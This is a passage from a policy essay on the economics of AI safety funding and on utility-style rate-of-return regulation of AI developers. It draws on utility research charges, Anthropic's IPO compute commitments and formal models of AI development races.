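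The gas industry also used the research to sell more gas. In 1997 its trade association told FERC, as evidence of GRI's success, that gas had won 67% of the market for heating new homes, its highest share ever, mainly because of better technology. A more efficient furnace saves gas for households that already use it, but it can also lead builders to choose gas over electricity, and existing customers have no obvious reason to pay for that. GRI's programme also included natural gas vehicles and power generation, which FERC expected to move to voluntary funding under its 1997 proposal. For two decades the surcharge had paid for research that helped sell gas as well as for safety research, which was easier to defend as a cost for every customer.

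### Pooled funds for AI safety

AI developers compete, so they have even less reason than the old electricity monopolies did to pay for research everyone can use. Each pays for safety work on its own models, but the pooled funds depend on voluntary contributions.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up a fund with several philanthropic donors in late 2023. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the fund has received over $10 million and that its latest projects were chosen from more than 100 proposals. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the money until it announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then. The companies' own association now manages a fund for independent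 research, which invites the same criticism as EPRI's industry committees.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs a larger scheme that combines public and private money. According to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026), it awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries in its first round. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed.

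Suppose developers with combined revenue of $135 billion a year had to pay 0.1% of it into a common fund. That would raise $135 million a year. If the developers passed the whole charge on to customers, someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay two cents more a month.

| Fund | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, 1996 | Member utilities, largely with customers' money | $300 million a year |
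| GRI, 1998 | Gas customers, unless their pipeline discounts the charge | $164 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropic donors | Over $10 million since 2023 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Governments and companies | £27 million |
| Charge of 0.1% (illustration) | All developers, or their customers | $135 million a year |

The comparison is rough, because EPRI and GRI paid for much besides safety. Electric utilities spent about 0.3% of their revenue on research of all kinds in 1994, so a charge of 0.1% for shared safety research alone would be fairly large by their standards. Each year it would raise more than ten times the AI Safety Fund's stated total, though researchers might not be able to use that much money well.

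A government could impose such a charge without regulating developers' prices or returns, but it would still have to decide which research to fund. Work that makes a model more reliable may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model easier to sell, much as better furnaces helped to sell gas. One option is to follow FERC's proposed division between core and voluntary research and use the charge to fund only results that no developer could profit from alone.

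The charge would also have to cover every developer selling in the country, including foreign ones. Otherwise customers could switch to developers that did not pay it, and the developers that did would face the same pressure to discount that drove pipelines out of GRI.

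## Applying a regulated return to an AI developer's computing capacity

A research charge would leave developers free to set their own prices. Some writers, and at least one member of Congress, want to go further and regulate parts of the AI industry like a utility. Their proposals mostly concern restrictions on ownership and obligations to serve customers.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing (renting out computers in data centres), models and applications. They would separate cloud companies from the businesses that run on their machines, much as a 1906 law stopped railroads from carrying the goods of companies they had a stake in. They would also require cloud companies to serve all customers at uniform, published prices. They mention that regulators have sometimes set utilities'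 prices while ensuring a reasonable return on capital, but they propose no particular return for AI.

*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that state utility commissions make cloud prices transparent, forbid discrimination between customers and make it easier to switch providers. It does not set a rate of return either.

Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for federal AI charters in October 2026 but has not yet introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any developer valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. The developer could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and would need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system. The article mentions no limit on prices or returns.

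Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, stresses that utility regulation never took a single form, so a regulator could adopt these rules without regulating returns. To set a return, a regulator would have to settle several questions that the proposals don't answer.

### Whether rented compute counts as capital

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good test case because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A rate base limited to what Anthropic owns would contain very little of the compute it uses.

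If the regulator treats rent on chips as an operating cost, the developer recovers the rent from customers but earns no return on it, so it has a reason to buy chips even when renting is cheaper.

If leases count as capital, the developer earns a return on chips that someone else paid for. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that Anthropic had about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. The leases run for five years, and five equal yearly payments adding up to that sum are worth about $129 billion today at an 8% cost of capital. If the allowed return were 10%, putting $129 billion in the rate base would give Anthropic's owners about $7.7 billion of excess return over the five years.

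The regulator would also have to decide how to treat contracts that either side can end. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows termination on 90 days' notice from March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). If only contracts that can't be cancelled earned a return, the developer would have a reason to give up its right to cancel, which is the easiest way to cut back when demand is lower than expected.

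An AI regulator could adapt the British water regulator's single allowance by putting a fixed share of all compute spending into the rate base, so that the developer earned the same return whether it rented or owned the capacity.

Jayapal's framework would make the question more pressing. A company that sold AI systems could not own its data centres, so it would have to rent all its compute. A separate infrastructure company would own the capital and would be the more natural place to apply an allowed return.

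### Chips that last five years

How much a developer would gain from a generous return depends on how long each purchase stays in the rate base. The table shows what $100 billion of equipment would yield if the allowed return were two percentage points above an 8% cost of capital and the equipment lost the same amount of value each year. (This is an illustration, and it ignores taxes.)

| Years to write off the equipment | Total excess return | Worth on the day of purchase |
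|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 5 | $6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 20 | $21 billion | $12.7 billion |
| 40 | $41 billion | $17.5 billion |

For chips written off over five years, the rate base is $100 billion in the first year, then $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. Two per cent of each year's rate base adds up to $6 billion. A long-lived asset such as a large dam would earn almost seven times as much in total for the same outlay.

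A single purchase of chips earns much less excess return than the forty-year asset, but a developer has to keep replacing chips. If it bought $100 billion of chips every five years for 40 years, it would collect $48 billion of excess return, slightly more than on the forty-year asset. Discounted to the start, the excess return is worth $15 billion to the owners on the chips and $17.5 billion on the forty-year asset. The developer is therefore still rewarded for holding a given amount of capital, though it has to spend $800 billion to get that reward. It also has to justify the spending eight times instead of once, which gives the regulator seven more chances to stop a mistake.

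The developer would want the regulator to assume that chips last a long time. Writing them off over six years instead of three would raise the excess return from $4 billion to $7 billion and lower customers' bills at first. But if the chips became obsolete after three years, $50 billion of their cost would still be on the books, and the regulator would have to make either customers or shareholders bear the loss.

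The people financing these chips are worried about their resale value. Banks and an investment firm agreed in October 2026 to fund $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. Broadcom promised that if Anthropic defaulted and the equipment sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom would pay the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considered these chips harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. A single depreciation period for all chips would probably be wrong for some.

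Buildings and power supplies last longer than chips. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years, long enough for four generations of five-year chips. Per dollar spent, the gap in the illustration is worth three and a half times as much on a 20-year asset as on a chip, so a regulated developer would have more reason to spend on data centres and gas turbines than on the latest processors.

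### When better software shrinks the rate base

A developer that replaces $20 billion of five-year chips every year would have a steady rate base of $60 billion. If its allowed return were two points above its cost of capital, it would earn $1.2 billion a year above that cost. It could then save $10 billion a year on chips if its engineers found a way to do the same work with half the compute. An unregulated developer could keep that saving, but the regulated one would keep it only until the next review. Its rate base would gradually fall to $30 billion, and its excess return to $600 million a year.

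Developers find such savings often. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% from Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For now, a developer short of compute would use the freed chips for other customers, so its rate base would not shrink. The incentive to neglect efficiency would matter more once the supply of compute caught up with demand.

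### Training runs and model weights

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use rather than serving customers. Anthropic books training as a research expense. A regulator who treated training the same way would let the developer recover its cost but earn no return on it, just as a utility recovers the cost of its maintenance crews.

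The regulator could instead treat a finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as an asset that serves customers for a year or two. It would then have to prevent the developer from charging customers twice for the same chips. In the $100 billion example, customers pay $30 billion for the chips in the first year, made up of $20 billion in depreciation and a $10 billion return. If the chips spend half their time training a new model, and the developer also records half of that $30 billion as the model's cost, customers will pay the same $15 billion again as the model depreciates.

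Older models raise a problem like that of Hope's gas wells, although Hope's customers had already paid for the wells and Anthropic's customers had not paid for its early models. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company had nearly $4.6 billion of revenue and $12.65 billion of operating expenses in 2025. Investors covered the difference. Those investors could fairly argue that their money belongs in the rate base, but regulators would find it hard to decide how much an old model is still worth.

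The regulator would also need a rule for how much of a failed training run's cost the developer could recover. If it could recover none, the developer would avoid uncertain experiments, but full recovery would give it little financial reason to stop a run that was going badly.

### Compute from an investor's cloud

Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic then spent much of that money on their cloud services, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. The two companies also resell Claude and compete with it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

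A regulator that let AI developers recover all their compute costs from customers would have to watch closely any deals with cloud companies that also invest in those developers. Suppose a cloud company invests $2 billion in a developer and then charges it $12 billion for compute worth $10 billion. The cloud company gets its $2 billion back and keeps its shares, and the developer has no reason to object because its customers repay the whole $12 billion.

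Commissions test a utility's purchases from an affiliate against market prices, but a rule for companies under common ownership might not cover these suppliers, because Anthropic's co-founders, not the suppliers, control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The market price is also hard to determine. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices it said were much higher than those in its long-term contracts. Compared with those prices, the inflated $12 billion might look cheap. The uniform published prices that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend would help establish a market price, though they recommend them for a different reason.

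Suppliers also lend to AI developers. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. A supplier can charge less for chips and more for finance, or the reverse, so the regulator would have to value the two together.

### What unit to price, and which year's costs

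Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. Usage-based sales made up 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Tokens are easy to count, but unlike kilowatt-hours they are not interchangeable. At a regulated price of $10 per million tokens, an answer of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. If the developer's next model uses 3,000 tokens to give the same answer, the customer pays three cents at the same regulated price.

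Pricing completed tasks would avoid this, but someone would have to define a task and check that the model had done it properly. Nie and colleagues argue that compute is easy to quantify and meter. An hour on a given chip is a reasonably standard product, which is another reason price regulation would suit cloud companies better than model developers.

The test year would cause more trouble than the unit. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were about 2.75 times its revenue, so a commission using that year would have had to nearly triple prices to cover them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and it came within $693 million of covering its operating costs at the prices it actually charged. If it had tripled those prices and sold the same amount, it would have made a very large profit, though in practice many customers would have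 left. A forecast test year would avoid stale costs, but Anthropic itself has underestimated how much compute it would need.

### Safety staff and safety compute

Under the usual rules, safety researchers' salaries would be an operating cost and the chips they use would be capital. A developer that cut a $500 million safety payroll to $400 million would keep $100 million a year until its next review. If it bought $1 billion of chips for safety testing, it would earn $60 million of excess return over five years. It would therefore prefer compute-heavy automated tests to people who read and question the results, much as the gas company gains more by replacing a pipe than by inspecting it.

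A developer can also redirect chips far more easily than a utility can move a pipe. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and serving customers. Chips bought for safety tests could be used to serve customers the next day. A ring-fenced account would therefore have to record hours of use as well as dollars, and the regulator would need access to the usage logs.

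The regulator could treat spending on staff and compute alike, perhaps by letting the developer recover safety salaries over several years with a return, as FERC did for utilities' cybersecurity expenses. Developers would then label as much work as possible "safety". The regulator would find these labels hard to check, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

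One of the largest costs of caution might not appear in a developer's accounts. If a developer delays a model by a month to test it further, it loses a month's sales but spends almost nothing extra. Because the lost sales aren't recorded as a cost, the developer can't recover them from customers, so a regulated return would do little to encourage the delay.

### What one unregulated developer has committed to spend

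Anthropic's published commitments grew quickly during the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. In October, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says the two figures are not comparable, because MarketWatch included spending that might never happen. By November 10, Anthropic was reporting $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the portion that falls before the end of 2030.

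| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expense in 2025 | $7.3 billion |
| Expense in the first nine months of 2026 | about $18.8 billion |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments projected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| All commitments, through 2045 | $900.9 billion |

Not all of this total is firm. About $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. A $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda became cancellable after Lambda failed to secure a site in time, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. But the total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

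Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. The commitments due in the following year alone slightly exceed that annual figure. The company has raised a great deal of money to help pay for them, including part of the proceeds from the record $81.3 billion share sale reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

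### Whether an allowed return would add to this

Anthropic made these commitments without a regulator guaranteeing it a return. It was turning customers away for lack of compute, and it told investors that staying at the frontier depended on getting more. In the third quarter it earned about $1.70 of revenue for every dollar of compute and infrastructure expense, though that is an average and the next dollar may bring in less. The two-point gap in the illustration is worth only six cents per dollar of chips, spread over five years, so it adds little incentive for a developer that believes its own forecasts.

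Nobody can observe how much the same company would have built under regulation, a problem the power-station studies also had. There is reason to doubt that an allowed return alone would lead to more building. Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's compute, says a shortage of power and labour limits building, and a higher return would not produce more of either. It could raise their price, because a developer that recovers its costs from customers can afford to outbid other buyers.

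The other reason is that a developer's cost of capital is probably well above a utility's. Broadcom's notes pay 9% to 13%, and the right to convert them into shares has additional value. If investors required 13% and a commission allowed 10%, owners would earn $9 billion less than they required over five years on every $100 billion of chips, and would build less. A commission could easily set the return too low if it compared developers with electric utilities.

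Anthropic's figures are a narrow basis for judging the industry, and they are unusual even compared with its own from a year earlier. But OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, whose costs several partners expect to share, suggests that Anthropic is not alone in building on this scale.

### Approving compute in advance

Regulation might restrain building more directly if a developer needed a certificate before signing a large compute contract, as a utility does before building a power station. The delay alone would slow building somewhat. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and it later added about $245 billion in minimum obligations. A commission that took nine months per case would still have been reviewing the early contracts when Anthropic signed the later ones.

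A regulator could also review Anthropic's investment in two stages, because the company secures data-centre space first and commits to most of the chips later. The regulator could approve a building, then decide whether to approve the chips when it knew more about demand or about the dangers of the models they would train.

The usual test for a certificate is whether the public needs the plant, and a developer with more customers than it can serve would pass easily. A legislature that wanted to limit compute for safety would need a different test. The certificate would also have to cover rented compute, including compute abroad, or developers would rent more of it.

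The larger danger is that approval makes it easier to raise money. South Carolina approved its reactors in advance and promised that customers would pay, and the utilities kept building for years. Approval restrains a developer only if it permits investment without promising that customers will repay the owners. A government can require such approval without calculating a rate base or an allowed return.

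### Whether AI developers are natural monopolies

Sitaraman describes natural monopoly as one of several features that have led governments to regulate a business as a utility. Others include high switching costs and network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. This history supports rules about access and ownership, but an allowed return depends more on monopoly, because a firm can collect its revenue requirement only if its customers cannot switch to another supplier.

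Narechania has argued elsewhere that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, and Anthropic's accounts give this some support. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and more than twice that on training, research and internal use. If a rival spends similar sums to build a similar model, it duplicates much of that work, as a second gas company would by laying pipes under the same street.

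But AI developers differ from gas companies in ways that weaken the comparison. The length of the streets determines how much pipe a gas company needs, whereas a developer chooses how much to spend on training, partly in response to its rivals. A developer also needs more chips to serve more customers. The market is concentrated, but it is not a monopoly. Observer cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of American companies' spending on language models through programming interfaces and OpenAI receives 31%. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

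If customers can leave, a regulated return limits the developer's gains without protecting it from losses. Take an investment with an equal chance of earning 30% or losing 10%, which earns 10% on average. If the regulator caps the return at 10%, the developer earns 10% if demand holds up and still loses 10% if it doesn't, so the average falls to zero and nobody will invest. To make the investment worthwhile again, the regulator would have to raise the cap to 30% or give the developer a protected market whose customers would cover the loss. A protected market would give the developer the same reason to build too much that utilities have.

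## Judging whether a regulated return would slow a race between AI developers

Some people might want a regulated return for AI developers even if they are not natural monopolies. Developers may skimp on safety to reach the market before their rivals, because they expect the winner to make an enormous profit. If a regulator limited that profit, each developer would have less to gain by hurrying. Whether this works depends on which profits the limit takes away and how much of the developers' spending the regulator repays.

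### Racing for a prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

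Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance rises from 50% to 67%.

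Armstrong and colleagues did not include a limit on returns, but its effect can be modeled through e. Suppose the winner earns a profit P, and every team also gets a benefit W from a successful AI, whoever builds it. Then e = P/(P + W). If P is three times W, e is 0.75 and two teams run a 33% risk of disaster. Halving the profit lowers e to 0.6 and the risk to 17%. But if the teams care only about profit, W is zero and e is 1 however small the profit is. The risk then stays at 50%, because halving the profit halves both what a team gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster.

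### Which profits the limit reduces

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the same problem in a more detailed model. Three developers divide their compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes stronger AI models. Faster capability research improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. When the prize makes up half of the industry's value and the developers share the other half whoever wins, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When the prize is a quarter of the industry's value, each puts in 8%, and the chance falls to 49%.

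To get that large an effect, a regulator would have to cut the prize by two thirds and leave the developers' other earnings alone. If it took half of everything, the prize would still be half of what remained, and the developers would race just as hard. If it limited their ordinary earnings but not the prize, it would make the race worse by raising the prize's share of the total. Gan finds that when the prize is three quarters of the industry's value, the developers put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

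*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers whose profits grow with their own capability and shrink with their rival's. A disaster costs them only their future profits, so taking a fixed share of all profits would not change their choices either. A return limit slows a race only if the developers have something to lose besides the profits it reduces, or if it mainly narrows the gap between the profits from winning and losing.

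An ordinary regulated return is poorly suited to slowing a race between AI developers, because it applies to every dollar in the rate base whether or not the developer wins. A cap on exceptionally high profits would work better.

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to spend half their compute on research. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the general idea, citing experimental evidence that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all. But an essay in Lawfare disputes that AI offers such a prize, arguing that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals and that AI products have few of the network effects that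 would keep a first mover dominant. If so, a return limit has less of a prize to remove, though developers who wrongly believe in the prize would still race for it.

### Repaying the costs of the race

Rate-of-return regulation also repays a firm's costs, which works against the limit on its profits. Suppose two developers compete for a prize V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other y, the first expects to make

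V × x/(x + y) − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². It stops spending when that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. The developers are alike, so x equals y and each spends V/4. If the regulator removes a share t of the prize and repays a share c of the spending, each spends

V(1 − t) / (4(1 − c))

For a prize of $400 billion, this gives:

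| Rule | Each developer's spending |
|---|---|
| No regulation | $100 billion |
| Half the prize removed | $50 billion |
| Half the prize removed, half the spending repaid | $100 billion |
| Half the prize removed, four fifths of the spending repaid | $250 billion |

Halving the prize while repaying half the cost does not change the race. Each developer's expected profit still falls from $100 billion to $50 billion, so a regulator who looked only at profits might think the race had slowed.

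A utility normally recovers all its approved costs, so c is 1. The formula then puts no limit on spending, because a developer that pays nothing to improve its chance of winning will always want to spend more. An allowed return above the cost of capital would also reward the developer for owning compute. The regulator could still stop the race by refusing to approve some of the spending, but that refusal would slow developers even without a limit on returns.

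The regulator could weaken this effect by applying something like the "used and useful" test and repaying only the winner, whose model serves the customers. If the regulator removed half the prize and repaid half the winner's costs, each developer would spend $80 billion. That is less than they would spend without regulation, but $30 billion more than if the regulator repaid nothing.

More spending is not always more dangerous, because some of it may go on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Their equations are:

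performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute a developer uses for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive that compute is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. The developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster.

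For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its compute for both capability and safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16% when θ is 1.5, because the gain in capability outweighs the extra safety work, but rise by 19% when θ is 0.5. Repaying compute costs has the same effect as a lower price, so it makes AI more dangerous when θ is above α/β and safer when θ is below it. Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values and did not prove them, and the right value of θ for future systems is unknown.

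Jensen and colleagues hold the prize fixed, so they did not test a limit on returns. In their equations, though, halving the prize doubles, relative to the prize, both the price of compute and the harm a developer suffers in a disaster. Repaying half the compute costs cancels the change in price but leaves the change in harm. The combination might therefore make developers somewhat more careful even if they spend as much as before, provided that a disaster would harm them beyond the loss of the prize.

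### Airlines that could not compete on price

Regulated rivals that can't compete on price may compete on service instead, as U.S. airlines did. Until Congress ended the system in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled domestic fares and decided which airlines could enter the market. A 1972 study by the economist Theodore Keeler, as described by GAO, estimated that unregulated fares were lower than the Board's. Keeler attributed the difference to a lack of price competition and too much competition in service, mainly through frequent flights.

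Suppose a route has 480 passengers a day, the fare is $100, and a 100-seat flight costs $6,000. Six flights would carry 80 passengers each and make a total profit of $12,000. But an airline with more departures attracts more passengers, so the rivals keep adding flights until there are eight, each with 60 passengers and no profit. Passengers get a better timetable, but they pay $100 when a $75 fare would have covered the cost of six flights.

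AI developers with regulated prices could compete in much the same way by releasing stronger models sooner. This could be worse than the airlines' extra flights, which were merely wasteful, because a stronger model released too early may be dangerous. But the Board's fares left the airlines a margin to spend on flights. A regulator that kept developers' returns close to their cost of capital would leave them very little for such competition, unless it also repaid whatever they spent.

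### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI limited its own investors' returns for several years. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit parent. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower limits for later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

Even a cap of 100 times the investment, like OpenAI's, could matter to an investor betting on a very unlikely success. If a dollar has a 1% chance of growing to $200 and is otherwise lost, it is worth $2 on average without the cap and $1 with it. The cap also limited only the largest profits, which is the approach the race models support, and OpenAI had no regulator repaying its costs.

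OpenAI later dropped the cap. In May 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Investors were also pressing for a change. SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

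OpenAI released ChatGPT and several generations of models while its cap on investors' returns was in force, so the cap did not stop it from competing. Nobody can tell whether it would have moved faster without the cap. The cap was voluntary, applied to a single company and may have been too high to influence everyday decisions, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of a lower, compulsory limit on every developer. It does show that a developer can abandon a voluntary cap when it needs more money than investors will provide under one.

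### Rivals abroad, other motives and lost funding

A national regulator can't limit the returns of a developer in another country. If the regulator in the numerical example halves the prize for only one of the two developers, that developer spends $44 billion and its rival spends $89 billion. Their combined spending falls by a third, instead of by half as it does when both prizes are halved, and the regulated developer's chance of winning drops from one half to one third. The rival slows slightly because it faces less competition, although a foreign government that wanted the technology for military reasons might not slow at all.

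Falling behind may also make the regulated developer less careful, since people in contest experiments often took more risks when they were unlikely to win. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting foreign governments and citizens buy shares in the leading developer, which might make them less willing to race against it. A return limit would make those shares less attractive. Bostrom also proposes that governments promise not to impose confiscatory taxes, and investors might see a tight limit on returns as much like such a tax.

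Developers may want to win for reasons other than money, such as prestige or a belief that they would handle the technology more responsibly than their rivals. Suppose each developer in the example values winning at another $200 billion for these reasons. Without regulation, each spends $150 billion. Removing half the monetary prize lowers that to $100 billion, and removing all of it still leaves $50 billion. If the regulator removes half the monetary prize and repays half the spending, each developer spends $200 billion, more than without regulation. Spending rises because the limit reduces only the monetary prize, while the repayment lowers the cost of trying to win for any reason.

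A tight limit on returns might slow a developer by driving its investors away. If every developer lost investors, the race would slow, but useful products would be lost too. If only one did, its rivals could hire its staff and rent the compute it gave up. A developer short of money might also cut routine safety work first, which regulated utilities already have reason to neglect.

### An exclusive franchise

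A government could remove domestic rivals by giving one developer an exclusive franchise, as it does with a local electricity network. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two competing developers always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would before stopping. Gan finds that reducing the number of developers in the three-developer model to two would cut the share of compute each puts into research from 50% to 11%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed.

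Jensen and colleagues reach a similar result without banning any developer. If the government makes compute cheap enough for one developer, its rivals can no longer compete, and the subsidized developer can put its effort into safety. A smaller subsidy can do harm because the developer uses it to race harder. The result also assumes that the prize does not grow with performance. A developer that earned more from a stronger model would still have a reason to keep racing.

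A regulated return makes more sense when one developer holds a franchise than when several are racing. Under a franchise, customers can't leave for a domestic rival, and the developer has nobody to outspend. But a monopolist keeps going until its own profits are at risk. That may be far beyond the point where the public would want it to stop, since most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

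Competition has some benefits for safety and progress that a franchise would give up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivals may deploy AI too early, but may also wait to learn from each other's experiments. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, points out that today's industry is highly innovative with only a few firms. It also argues that monopoly power can be essential to innovation, so even regulating a franchise's profits could reduce innovation. Bostrom describes versions with one leading company and with several, but does not choose between them. With several, he notes, one company may hold back a harmful product only for another to sell it. A single company would hold a great deal of power, and the franchise would not restrain rivals abroad.

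### Limiting the pace directly

In 2026 the developers began asking for ways to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

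These statements suggest that the developers' main difficulty is trusting one another to slow down, which a smaller prize would ease but not remove. Fudenberg and Koh find that two profit-seeking developers can sometimes hold back without government involvement, because each wants to avoid a disaster that would end its profits. They only race when the risk of disaster is low, and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, both developers racing is no longer stable. Holding back is harder if a developer can keep new capabilities secret, since it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model chose their safety levels once and could not respond to each other's restraint.

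One developer can achieve little by itself. In Gan's model of three developers, if one almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that binds all three could lower that chance to 6% by lengthening the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

Few governments would accept such a delay while foreign rivals kept working. If the rule can delay developers by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, only slightly lower than the 49% from shrinking the prize to a quarter of the industry's value. A regulator might find it easier to limit research compute than to separate the prize from a developer's other profits, but the regulator would need to see how each developer used its chips.

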